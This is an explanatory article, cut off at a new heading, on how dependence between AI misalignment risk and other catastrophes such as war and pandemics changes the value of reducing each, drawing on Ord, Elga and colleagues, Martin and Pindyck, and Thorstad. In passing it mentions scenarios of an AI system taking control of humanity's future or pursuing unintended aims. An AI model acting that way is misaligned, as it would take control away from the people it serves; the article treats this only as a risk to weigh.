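# How dependence between AI risk and other catastrophes changes the value of reducing each

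## What does it mean for catastrophes to depend on each other?

Someone with money, time or political influence can use it to lower the risk of a catastrophe from AI, war or pandemics. A catastrophe here is an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Knowing what lowering each risk is worth helps in choosing which one to work on.

People usually estimate the value of reducing one risk at a time. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) gives a simple example: if mathematicians can cut the probability that AI causes human extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. This calculation leaves out every other danger. Some of those eight million people might die in a pandemic or a nuclear war instead, and work that makes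 AI safer might make a war more or less likely.

A terminal catastrophe, such as extinction, is one that alone ends humanity's prospects, so later catastrophes add nothing to the loss. A survivable catastrophe is one that humanity outlives, though it may make a terminal one more or less likely. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that some global catastrophes would lead to extinction and others would not. The same kind of event can be either type. For example, a pandemic would be survivable if it killed a tenth of humanity and terminal if it killed everyone. An AI misalignment catastrophe is one that AI systems cause by pursuing aims their makers did not intend.

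Total risk is the probability that at least one terminal catastrophe happens in a given period, often a century. The value of reducing a particular risk is the resulting fall in total risk. *Total existential risk*, an online reference entry, explains that different reductions can be compared this way because terminal catastrophes are assumed to differ in probability but not in how bad they are.

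### Two events in numbers

The marginal probability of an event is its probability regardless of whether the other events happen. The joint probability of two events is the probability that both happen. Two events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other, in which case their joint probability is the product of their marginal probabilities. Dependence is positive if learning that one happened raises the probability of the other, and negative if it lowers it.

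The table applies these definitions to a survivable great-power war and a terminal AI misalignment catastrophe. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| | Independence | Positive dependence | Negative dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, then AI catastrophe | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| War only | 18% | 15% | 19% |
| AI catastrophe only | 8% | 5% | 9% |
| Neither | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| Chance of AI catastrophe, given a war | 10% | 25% | 5% |

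In every column the marginal probability of war is 20 percent and that of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, so nobody could tell from those two figures alone which column describes the world. Total risk is also 10 percent in every column, because humanity survives the war. The columns differ in how far preventing the war might lower that 10 percent. Dependence runs in both directions, even where causation does not. In the middle column, someone who learned only that an AI catastrophe had happened should raise their estimate of the chance of an earlier war from 20 percent to 50 percent, although AI played no part in starting the war.

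When both events are terminal, the overlap between them also changes total risk. A second terminal catastrophe would have nothing left to destroy, so "both happen" means that each would have happened if the other had not come first. The arithmetic is the same as for ordinary mishaps. Savage, in *Why Was RiskRollup.com Available?*, imagines one city with a 60 percent chance of a power outage next year and another with a 70 percent chance. If the outages are independent, the chance of at least one is 88 percent, not the 130 percent that comes from adding the two, because the chance that both cities escape is 40 percent of 30 percent, or 12 percent.

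That multiplication assumes the outages are independent. If the first city went dark only when the second did, the chance of at least one outage would be 70 percent. If the outages overlapped as little as their probabilities allow, it would be 100 percent. With the marginal probabilities held fixed, positive dependence concentrates outages in the same years and leaves more years without any.

### Where dependence comes from

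Sometimes one catastrophe causes another. The entry *Compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change, which may pose only a small existential risk by itself but could trigger an AI race by raising international tensions. Part of the risk from climate change would then take the form of risk from AI.

Two catastrophes can also share a cause. If international cooperation breaks down, states may be more likely to fight, slower to report an outbreak and less able to agree on limits for AI, even if none of these problems causes another. In his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions two relevant cases. The United States and Russia would have to negotiate a successor to their last major nuclear treaty while on terrible terms, and mistrust between two great powers got in the way of a reckoning over whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. These cases show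 how bad relations could drive both nuclear and pandemic risk, though they don't prove that they do.

The remaining source of dependence is in the estimates. Even if two events do not affect each other and have no common cause, people's probabilities for them can rise and fall together because both rest on the same uncertain assumption. Ord gives an example in the podcast interview *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025). In 1980 scientists worked out that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by filling the air with dust that blocked the sunlight, and Carl Sagan and others then realised that soot from a nuclear war might do something similar. Until then, 38 years into the nuclear age, nobody had really understood how the bombs could threaten humanity as a whole. Evidence about asteroids changed the estimate of the danger from nuclear war because both dangers depend on what happens to life under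 a darkened sky. Forecasts of an AI takeover and of AI-designed pathogens may be linked in the same way, since both depend on the assumption that AI systems will become much more capable. If they do not, both forecasts are too high.

This matters to anyone choosing what to work on, because preventing a war can cut a causal link and repairing cooperation can weaken a common cause, but nobody can change whether a shared assumption is true. Research may show that the assumption is false, but that corrects the estimate of the danger without changing the danger itself. Ord makes the same distinction about climate change. Emissions are on a lower path than business as usual would have produced, because people acted. The likely range for climate sensitivity, which is the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, narrowed from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C because scientists learned more. So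 even when two risk estimates move together, lowering one risk may not lower the other.

### Counting each outcome once

Two risks can depend on each other only if they are distinct, and with AI it is often unclear whether they are. If a misaligned AI starts a nuclear war that ends humanity, one analyst might count this as AI risk, another might count it as nuclear risk, and a third might mistakenly count it as both.

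In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, Ord raises the related worry that AI is too vague a category to be a specific threat. It is a bit like naming biology as the threat when the real fear is a particular bioweapon. He describes four scenarios: an AI system takes control, people use AI to seize power, AI advice helps somebody build a weapon such as an engineered virus, or humanity gradually loses its income and influence to machines. The engineered virus could equally be counted as a pandemic.

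Counting each outcome once, under its first cause, settles most of these cases. The first cause is the earliest event that set the outcome going. If a misaligned AI launches the missiles, the outcome is an AI misalignment catastrophe, because the missiles are only the means. If terrorists design a virus with an AI that does exactly as they ask, the outcome is an engineered pandemic. The case is harder if a war pushes governments to build AI in a hurry and the AI then destroys them. The war raised the probability of that outcome but didn't set it going, so the outcome still counts under AI. The war is a risk factor, and its influence appears as positive dependence between war and AI catastrophe. This distinction is not always clear. A state that releases an untested AI weapon during a war has arguably both raised the probability of a catastrophe and set it going.

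Another made-up example shows what goes wrong without the rule. Suppose that over some period there is a 2 percent chance that a misaligned AI ends humanity by starting a nuclear war, an 8 percent chance that it ends humanity in another way, and a 1 percent chance that people start a nuclear war that ends humanity. If only one of these outcomes can happen, the total risk is 11 percent. An analyst who counts the AI-started war under both AI and nuclear war will put AI risk at 10 percent and nuclear risk at 3 percent, and add them to get a total of 13 percent.

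Double counting also makes the two catastrophes look dependent. Independent events with probabilities of 10 and 3 percent would coincide 0.3 percent of the time. In the careless analyst's figures they coincide 2 percent of the time, nearly seven times as often. This looks like a strong link, but it appears only because the analyst counted one catastrophe under two names.

The rule determines which risk an outcome counts toward, not who can prevent it. For example, tighter control of nuclear weapons might well prevent some outcomes that count as AI risk.

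### Ord's estimates, and what has changed since

The best-known list of these risks is in Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which gives his personal estimates of the chance that each one causes an existential catastrophe within a century. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse without recovery or a permanent dystopia, which is close to the idea of a terminal catastrophe. He dates the event to the point of no return, which may come well before the deaths. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris went through most of the figures with him in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), and the commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* covers the rest.

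| Source of risk | Ord's 2020 estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
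| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

The separate entries in this list are compatible with any total risk between 10 and 19 percent. The podcast's host told listeners that they add up to one in six, but they sum to about 19 percent. If the risks were independent, the total would be about 18 percent. If every smaller catastrophe could occur only in worlds already heading for an AI catastrophe, the total would be 10 percent. Ord's own estimate of the total is one in six, or just under 17 percent.

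Ord's figures are too imprecise for the gap between 18 and 17 to be evidence of hidden dependence. He rounded them and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether even that margin is wide enough. The commentary also points out that the book doesn't make clear whether "unaligned AI" includes people misusing obedient systems, or AI that destabilises nuclear strategy. The list also has no separate entry for great-power war, although Ord attributes more than a percentage point of existential risk to it.

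One kind of dependence arises when several risks depend on how humanity responds to them. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his one-in-six estimate assumes humanity will respond to the dangers, and that it would be about one in three if humanity mostly kept ignoring them. He expects near misses to make people take both AI and engineered pandemics more seriously. If they don't, his estimates for both are too low.

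The list was also meant to guide action. According to *A critique of The Precipice*, Ord holds that resources should go to each risk in proportion to its contribution to total risk when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which are more tractable. The critique objects that he makes hardly any effort to estimate tractability.

The figures are now more a historical record than a forecast. Almost four years after the book came out, Ord saw less existential risk from climate change and more from nuclear war, citing the invasion of Ukraine and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. He saw changes in both directions on pandemics. Covid-19 had exposed weak institutions, but several vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years.

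Ord has been less definite about AI. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produces the podcast, asked him whether his 1 in 10 estimate had risen or fallen, and he was not sure. He thought it very lucky that the leading systems had learned from human writing and were not agents by default, but he worried that companies racing each other would cut corners. He had originally reached 10 percent by multiplying two guesses: a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20 percent chance that they then lose control of their future. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning systems able to take over the world if they wanted to. That puts the chance of such systems this century above 50 percent, so unless his estimate of the chance of losing control has fallen, the product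 is now above 10 percent too.

Other people's estimates vary widely. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 percent. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts it at about 50 percent. Adding the risks together becomes less reliable as the estimate rises. If we replace Ord's 10 percent for AI with Irving's 50 percent and keep the rest of Ord's list, adding the risks gives a total of 59 percent, while treating them as independent gives 54 percent. With Ord's own figures, the two methods differ by only about one percentage point.

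## What is reducing one risk worth when other risks remain?

Preventing one terminal catastrophe is worth less when another may follow. If humanity avoids an AI misalignment catastrophe and then dies out in a pandemic, the work on AI has only delayed a terminal catastrophe. This is true even when the two risks are independent, but dependence changes how likely humanity is to face both.

### Survival as a product

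If terminal catastrophes are independent, humanity's chance of surviving a period is the product of its chances of escaping each one. With two risks, p and q, that chance is (1 − p)(1 − q). Cutting the first risk by d raises the chance of survival to (1 − p + d)(1 − q), so total risk falls by d(1 − q). With any number of risks, cutting one by d lowers total risk by d times the chance of surviving all the others.

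If the risks Ord lists in *The Precipice* are independent, the chance of surviving all the risks other than AI is about 91 percent, so reducing AI risk by one percentage point lowers total risk by 0.91 points. Reducing the risk from engineered pandemics by one point lowers total risk by only 0.85 points, because the remaining risks include AI. On the same figures, Gowers's estimate of eight million expected lives would shrink by about 9 percent if the other dangers would also kill everyone.

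Other risks cancel out when comparing work on AI with work on pandemics, because an asteroid that ends humanity, for example, makes both equally useless. The relative value of reducing each risk depends only on the chances of surviving the two, here 96.7 percent for engineered pandemics and 90 percent for AI. A percentage point off the AI risk is therefore worth about 7 percent more than a point off the pandemic risk.

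When other risks remain, a small reduction in one risk can be worth more than a much larger reduction in another. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) imagine that humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. One project would raise the 4 percent to 9 percent, and a rival would raise the 40 percent to 80 percent, which looks eight times as good. But the chance of surviving both starts at 1.6 percent, and the first project raises it to 3.6 percent while the second raises it only to 3.2 percent. The first does better because its 5-point gain is multiplied by the 40 percent chance of surviving the other catastrophe, while the second's 40-point gain is multiplied by only 4 percent.

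### Dividing a budget

The philosopher Elga and his co-authors also worked out how to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. In their model, each dollar spent on a risk raises the chance of surviving it by a constant amount, called the risk's addressability. The best division depends on each risk's baseline chance of survival divided by its addressability. They call this ratio complacency because a higher value means that the risk deserves less attention.

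The ratio matters because the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances of surviving each risk. A dollar that moves one factor from 4 to 5 percent raises the product by a quarter, while a dollar that moves another from 40 to 41 percent raises it by a fortieth. So the first dollars should go to the risk with the lowest ratio. That ratio rises as the risk becomes easier to survive, and once it reaches the next-lowest ratio, the two risks should share further spending equally, and so on until the money runs out. If the budget is T and the best plan funds k risks, each of them receives T/k plus the amount by which its starting ratio falls below the average for those k risks.

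In a made-up example, the budget is $100 million, and the chances of surviving risks A, B and C without spending are 30, 40 and 80 percent. Spending the entire budget on one risk would add 50 percentage points to the chance of surviving A, 40 for B or 10 for C. Dividing each initial chance by the corresponding gain gives ratios of 0.6, 1.0 and 8.0. The first $40 million goes to A, which raises its ratio to 1.0. A and B then split the remaining $60 million, and C gets nothing.

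| Spending on A, B and C | Chance of surviving all three |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6% |
| $33.3 million each | 20.7% |
| $100 million on A | 25.6% |
| $70 million, $30 million and nothing | 27.0% |

The equal split does worst of the three ways of spending the money, yet people tend to favour it. In their first experiment, Elga and colleagues asked people in the United States to act as the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. Participants divided a hypothetical $100 million among three disasters, knowing how likely each one was and how much spending the full budget on it would lower that probability. They each did this for six problems from a pool of 120. The analysis covers the 783 people who finished and passed an attention check.

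On average, participants spread the money too evenly. On a scale from zero (everything spent on one risk) to 1.10 (an equal three-way split), the best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' allocations averaged 1.03. Averaging may explain part of this gap, since the mean of several lopsided but different choices looks more even than the choices themselves.

People also paid too little attention to the baseline chance of survival. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula, with one weight for addressability and another for baseline survival, to both the participants' choices and the best allocations. The participants' weight on addressability was four-fifths of the ideal, but their weight on baseline survival was only about a quarter of the ideal. They understood that money should go where it has the most effect, but they mostly missed that a given improvement counts for more against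 a catastrophe that humanity will probably not survive.

Elga and colleagues suspected that the wording had caused the poor allocations, so they ran a second experiment with the same problems. They described each project to 797 people as raising the chance of avoiding a disaster instead of lowering the chance that it happens. They also told another 492 people the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which is another form of the key ratio. This brought the total to 2,072 people. Neither change improved the allocations. The factor seems to have confused people, as 59 percent of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

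Elga and colleagues recommend showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with the total risk that would remain, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. This seems sensible, although the experiments tested members of the public on abstract disasters and nobody has yet repeated them with policymakers. The model also has constant returns, whereas real projects usually achieve less with each extra dollar, so spreading money across projects is a smaller mistake in practice than in the experiment.

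### When the risks are small

The same arithmetic applies to choosing a career. In *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, Jonas Moss supposes that a whole career would lower the probability of one catastrophe from p to p − d, and finds that the best career is the one with the largest d/(1 − p). In Moss's example, an AI catastrophe has a probability of 90 percent and a biological one 10 percent. The divisor is then 0.1 for AI and 0.9 for biology, so biology is the better choice only for someone who would lower biological risk by more than nine times as much as they would lower AI risk.

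Moss imagines somebody who could lower biological and asteroid risk by equal amounts, and AI risk by less. Moss finds that this person's work on biological risk would be worth 10 percent more than their work on asteroids, and that their work on AI would also be worth more than their work on asteroids. The person might have expected biological and asteroid work to be equally valuable, and ruled out AI.

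The effect is even stronger if a project can remove a whole risk. With Moss's three risks, humanity has an 8.9 percent chance of survival. Removing the AI risk would raise that to 89 percent, while removing the biological risk would raise it only to 9.9 percent. Although the AI risk is nine times as large as the biological risk, removing it would increase the chance of survival by 81 times as much.

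These numbers are extreme, and Vasco Grilo objected to the study by Elga and colleagues for that reason on the Effective Altruism Forum. One of its sample problems gives three disasters probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 percent, so the chance of surviving all three is less than 0.1 percent. Grilo believes that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction in the near term is close to 100 percent. If so, every factor in the product of survival chances is close to one, and an analyst can simply add up the risk reductions and fund whichever project offers the largest reduction per dollar.

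Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all the risks are near zero, and noted that Ord says the same in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Grilo replied that risks of 10 percent are already small enough. Elga then calculated that if the chance of surviving one risk is 90 percent and the chance of surviving another is 99 percent, slightly raising the first chance does 10 percent more good than raising the second by the same amount. If the first chance is 80 percent, raising it does about 24 percent more good. He accepted that the difference is modest when every chance of survival is above 90 percent.

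How much the rule matters in practice depends mostly on the size of the AI risk. With Ord's 10 percent, removing a percentage point of AI risk is worth 7 percent more than removing a point of engineered pandemic risk, a trivial difference compared with the uncertainty in his estimates. With Irving's 50 percent, it is worth almost twice as much. But a point may be much harder to remove from one risk than from the other.

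Moss shows that people who are uncertain about the probabilities can still use the rule by putting their average estimates into the formula, provided that their uncertainty about each cause is independent of their uncertainty about the others. A reader doubted this condition because some unknowns, such as humanity's chance of recovering from a collapse, affect several risks at once. Moss replied that uncertainty about AI is probably unrelated to uncertainty about pandemics, but this is hard to accept for pathogens designed with the help of AI.

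### Catastrophes that humanity survives

In *Averting Catastrophes*, the economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) reach the opposite result for survivable catastrophes, finding that a second danger can make it more valuable to avert the first. Their catastrophes permanently lower consumption, but many are far milder than those discussed so far, including storms that lower it by 1 percent. They also measure value differently, using willingness to pay, which is the largest share of its consumption that society would give up, now and forever, to avert the event.

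Their result depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly the value of an extra unit of consumption rises as people get poorer. At a value of 1, losing half of one's consumption is equally bad for rich and poor people, and above 1 it is worse for poor people. Martin and Pindyck report that economists usually put the number between 2 and 5.

They begin with an example that has two dates, today and a later one. Consumption today is 1. Two catastrophes will certainly strike by the later date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption, so both together would leave 0.25. Relative risk aversion is 2, so welfare at each date is minus one divided by consumption. The last column of the table assumes that averting a catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption at both dates.

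| Catastrophes averted | Later consumption, before costs | Welfare if averting is free | Welfare at a cost of 0.35 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | −5 | −5 |
| One | 0.5 | −3 | −4.62 |
| Both | 1 | −2 | −4.73 |

Averting one catastrophe while the other remains improves welfare from −5 to −3. Society's willingness to pay for this is 40 percent of its consumption at both dates, because giving that up would return welfare to −5 (−3 divided by 0.6). If there were only one possible catastrophe, averting it would improve welfare from −3 to −2, and by the same calculation society would pay 33 percent. It would pay 60 percent to avert both, which is less than twice the 40 percent it would pay to avert one while the other remains.

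If each project costs 0.35, the best policy is to avert exactly one catastrophe, even though both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test (0.40 is more than 0.35). Once society has averted one, it would pay only a third of what it has left to avert the other, and a third is less than the cost of 0.35.

The second catastrophe changes the value of averting the first because it leaves people with less consumption. Halving their consumption then takes away a smaller amount, but each unit lost matters more. With relative risk aversion of 2, the second effect is stronger, because the fall from 1 to 0.5 lowers welfare by one unit and the fall from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers it by two. At a risk aversion of exactly 1 the two effects cancel, and below 1 the first is stronger, so the background danger lowers willingness to pay.

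### Choosing which to avert

In their full model, Martin and Pindyck assume that catastrophes of each type strike at random, can strike repeatedly, and are independent of other types. To find the best policy, they convert each willingness to pay, w, into a benefit B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1, where η is relative risk aversion, and convert each cost into a number K in the same way. The best set of catastrophes to avert is the one with the highest value of one plus the sum of its benefits, divided by the product of (1 + K) for each member.

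This means that picking the best project first and then adding others can go wrong. In one of their examples, society would pay up to half of its consumption to avert the first of three catastrophes, and averting it costs one-third. Society would pay up to three-eighths to avert each of the other two, which cost one-fifth each to avert. Averting only the first scores 1.33, better than averting either of the others alone. Averting all three scores 1.37, but averting only the second and third scores 1.41, the highest of all.

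Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven real dangers, using what they call very rough numbers. The last column of the table gives the values of risk aversion, 2 or 4, at which averting each catastrophe is part of the best policy.

| Catastrophe | Expected number per year | Average fall in consumption | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, risk aversion 2 | Willingness to pay, risk aversion 4 | Avert at |
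|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | about 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 2 and 4 |
| Climate | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | 4 only |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% | 2 and 4 |
| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% | 2 only |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% | 2 and 4 |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% | 2 only |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | Neither |

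Averting any one of the seven catastrophes on its own is worth more than it costs at both levels of risk aversion, but the best policy never averts all seven. At a risk aversion of 2, the amounts society would pay to avert each catastrophe separately add up to 46 percent of consumption, but it would pay only 34 percent to avert them all. Averting bioterrorism takes priority over averting a climate catastrophe at the lower level of risk aversion. The order reverses at the higher level because a climate catastrophe is rare and severe, and higher risk aversion gives more weight to severe losses.

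Martin and Pindyck's list works better as a demonstration of the method than as advice, because some of the inputs are weak and it leaves out AI and nuclear war. For the virus, they assume that the next great pandemic would kill 3.5 percent of people, roughly as the 1918 influenza did, and count each death as equivalent to a fivefold loss of consumption. Their rate for nuclear terrorism is an average of two very different guesses, about 50 percent and about 5 percent over ten years. The rates for floods, storms and earthquakes come from data on individual countries, so they describe national disasters, while the virus strikes the whole world.

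Some policies work against more than one danger. Martin and Pindyck handle these by merging the catastrophes into a single type, whose rate is the sum of the separate rates and whose losses are a mixture of the two kinds. If a policy would stop only some attacks of each kind, they merge only those attacks. At a risk aversion of 4, for instance, a separate programme against bioterrorism is not worth its cost of 3 percent of consumption, but society would still benefit if the programme against nuclear terrorism also stopped biological attacks at no extra cost. Merging accounts for shared remedies but not for one catastrophe setting off another, because each kind still arrives independently.

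### Why the two results differ

A remaining terminal risk always lowers the value of reducing other risks, because if the terminal catastrophe strikes, nobody is left to benefit from having avoided a different one. Survivors of a lesser catastrophe are poorer, so they have less to lose, but a further loss of the same size hurts them more. If their risk aversion is above 1, the second effect is larger, and a remaining survivable risk raises the value of reducing other risks.

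The difference also affects what to do after one risk has been removed. Suppose two independent terminal risks each have a 50 percent chance of ending humanity. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, and then removing the other raises it from 50 to 100 percent, so the second success is worth twice as much as the first. By contrast, in Martin and Pindyck's example with two dates, society would pay 40 percent of its consumption to avert the first catastrophe but only a third of what remained to avert the second.

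Their formula for welfare shouldn't be applied to extinction. With a risk aversion of 1 or more, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so any chance of losing everything would outweigh all other considerations. To include extinction, an economist would have to give it a separate value. Total risk also differs from welfare because it is only a probability and leaves out how well people live if they survive. If AI is the only terminal risk and a survivable war is independent of it, lowering AI risk by one percentage point lowers total risk by a full point, however poor the war leaves people.

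### Risk in later centuries

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad extends the product of survival chances beyond this century and concludes that high risk makes it less valuable to survive the present century. He measures value in centuries of human existence instead of by the fall in total risk. In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, each century is worth a fixed amount v and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20 percent per century and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1 percent.

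Now suppose people halve the risk in this century alone. If it starts at 20 percent, the chance of survival rises by ten percentage points. Surviving the century is worth five centuries in total, counting the present one, so the gain is worth half a century. If the risk starts at 2 percent, the chance of survival rises by only one point, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again worth half a century. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f times v, whatever the level of risk. A cut of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when risk is high. Taking one point off a 20 percent risk gains a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century if the risk is 2 percent.

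Thorstad tries several ways of making the future more valuable. If value grows linearly from one century to the next, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half a century, and cutting a 0.2 percent risk by a tenth is worth fifty centuries. He also considers an action that lowers risk by a tenth in every future century. If the risk is 20 percent per century, even this is worth only five-ninths of a century.

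Later risks multiply the value of every risk reduction made today by the same factor, as long as those reductions don't change the later risks. They therefore don't affect a choice between working on AI and working on pandemics, but they do affect a choice between either of these and relieving poverty now, which is the kind of comparison that concerns Thorstad.

The conclusion changes if the present danger is temporary. If risk stays at 20 percent per century for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.1 percent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. That value drops to 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares the short period to a weekend on which a person has a 20 percent chance of dying each day, with a long life likely afterwards. It makes sense for that person to spend heavily on surviving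 the weekend. If the same daily danger lasted a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would cut risk by the huge factor required. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but asteroids are a tiny part of the risk Ord lists, and a misaligned AI or an engineered virus could probably reach nearby colonies. Thorstad does not examine the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that could manage the other risks.

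## How does dependence change that worth?

If two terminal catastrophes tend to occur in the same possible futures, removing either risk is worth less than it would be if they were independent. If humanity could survive either catastrophe alone but not both together, the same correlation makes removing either risk worth more. Preventing a survivable catastrophe, such as a war, lowers total risk only if it would have made a terminal catastrophe more likely.

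### Subtracting the overlap

Let a and b be the probabilities of two terminal catastrophes, and j the probability that both happen. Adding a and b counts the overlap twice, so total risk is a + b − j. Removing the first risk without changing the probability of the second lowers total risk to b, so it is worth a − j, the probability that the first catastrophe happens and the second doesn't. Likewise, removing the second is worth b − j. If the two catastrophes are independent, j equals a times b, which gives the product rule that Elga and colleagues used.

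The separate probabilities limit j but don't determine it. Two events can't coincide more often than the rarer one happens, so j is at most the smaller of a and b. It can be as low as zero unless a and b add up to more than 1, in which case j is at least the excess. The two power outages with probabilities of 60 and 70 percent must therefore coincide at least 30 percent of the time. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet. According to *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, George Boole found the matching limits on the chance of at least one event, and Fréchet showed that nobody can tighten them without knowing more than the separate probabilities.

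The table uses made-up probabilities of 10 percent for an AI misalignment catastrophe and 5 percent for an engineered pandemic, both terminal.

| Overlap | Both happen | Total risk | Worth of removing AI risk | Worth of removing pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15% | 10 points | 5 points |
| Independence | 0.5% | 14.5% | 9.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Largest possible | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 0 points |

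In the bottom row, the pandemic strikes only in worlds where AI would have ended humanity anyway, so preventing it achieves nothing. Removing the AI risk is still worth 5 of its full 10 points. The overlap reduces the value of removing either risk by the same number of points, but this is a proportionally larger loss for the smaller risk, so the value of removing that risk is more sensitive to dependence.

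Analysts often compare risks by their probabilities alone. *A critique of The Precipice* says the ratio of two probabilities roughly gives the relative value of eliminating the two risks. If AI has a 1 in 6 chance of causing extinction and an asteroid has a 1 in 100,000 chance, eliminating the AI risk is at least 17,000 times as valuable. In the table, the AI catastrophe is twice as probable as the other. Removing the AI risk is worth exactly twice as much if the catastrophes never coincide and 2.1 times as much if they are independent. With the largest overlap, only removing the AI risk has any value. The ratio of the probabilities is therefore the minimum relative value of removing the more probable risk, as long as either catastrophe would be terminal.

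When both risks are small, wrongly assuming independence is much more likely to exaggerate the value of removing one than to understate it. Two unlikely events seldom coincide even if they are independent, so negative dependence can reduce the overlap only slightly. In the table, it can add only half a point to the worth of removing the AI risk, while positive dependence can subtract 4.5 points. This changes if one risk is large. With Irving's 50 percent for AI and the same 5 percent for a pandemic, removing the pandemic risk is worth 2.5 points under independence, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 5.

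Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2019), a blog on causal inference, has interactive plots of the gap between the bounds. The gap is widest when both probabilities are near 50 percent and almost closes when either is near 0 or 100 percent. For rare catastrophes, though, the gap is narrow only in percentage points. Removing a risk of 1 in 1,000 is worth at most 0.1 percentage points, and overlap with a larger risk can reduce that to zero.

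### Cutting part of a risk

Most measures lower a risk without removing it. Suppose a measure prevents an AI catastrophe in scenarios whose total probability is d. A terminal pandemic strikes anyway in some of those scenarios, so total risk falls by d times the chance that no pandemic strikes in them. If the measure works equally well in every AI scenario, that chance is 1 − j/a. With the probabilities in the table, cutting AI risk by one percentage point then lowers total risk by 0.95 points under independence and by 0.5 points with the largest overlap.

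However, few measures work equally well in every world. With the largest overlap, half of the AI risk lies in worlds where a pandemic would also strike. If those are the worlds where governments have stopped cooperating, an international safety standard that works only among cooperating governments would prevent AI catastrophes in worlds without a pandemic, so each point it took off the AI risk would be worth a full point. A technical safeguard that helped only where cooperation had failed would be worth nothing unless somebody also stopped the pandemic. Both measures might lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by the same amount, so a forecast of AI risk alone would not show which was worth more.

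Engineers face a similar problem when they decide which part of a machine to improve. Many use a measure that Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, the rate at which the whole system's reliability rises as one component becomes more reliable. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, lists other ways to calculate it, such as taking the difference between the system's reliability when the component works and when it has failed. He warns that the standard definition is unusable when components depend on each other. Miziuła and Navarro, in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, point out that calculations that agree when components are independent can give different answers when they are dependent.

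The disagreement can be very large. Treat humanity as a system that works only if neither catastrophe strikes, and consider the pandemic in the bottom row of the table:

- Someone who learns that no pandemic will strike should put the chance of survival at 94.7 percent, and someone who learns that one will strike should put it at zero. The difference is 94.7 points.
- If somebody forced a pandemic to happen or not to happen, without affecting AI, the chance of survival would be zero or 90 percent. The difference is 90 points.
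- If people made the pandemic slightly less likely and the pattern of dependence stayed the same, the chance of survival would not change at all.

Under independence, all three calculations give 90 points per unit of probability. In this example, though, the correct answer for someone deciding whether to work on pandemics is zero, because every pandemic they could prevent would have struck a world that AI was going to destroy. The other two calculations also count the harm a pandemic would do in worlds where no pandemic was coming. Miziuła and Navarro use the rate of change as their definition and a copula to represent the pattern of dependence.

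A measure against one risk may also change the other. If it removes the AI risk but changes the pandemic risk from b to c, it is worth a − j + b − c. Suppose a ban on advanced AI removed the AI risk but deprived researchers of tools for designing vaccines, which raised the pandemic risk from 5 to 6 percent. If the two risks were independent before the ban, the ban would be worth 8.5 percentage points instead of 9.5.

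### When only both together are terminal

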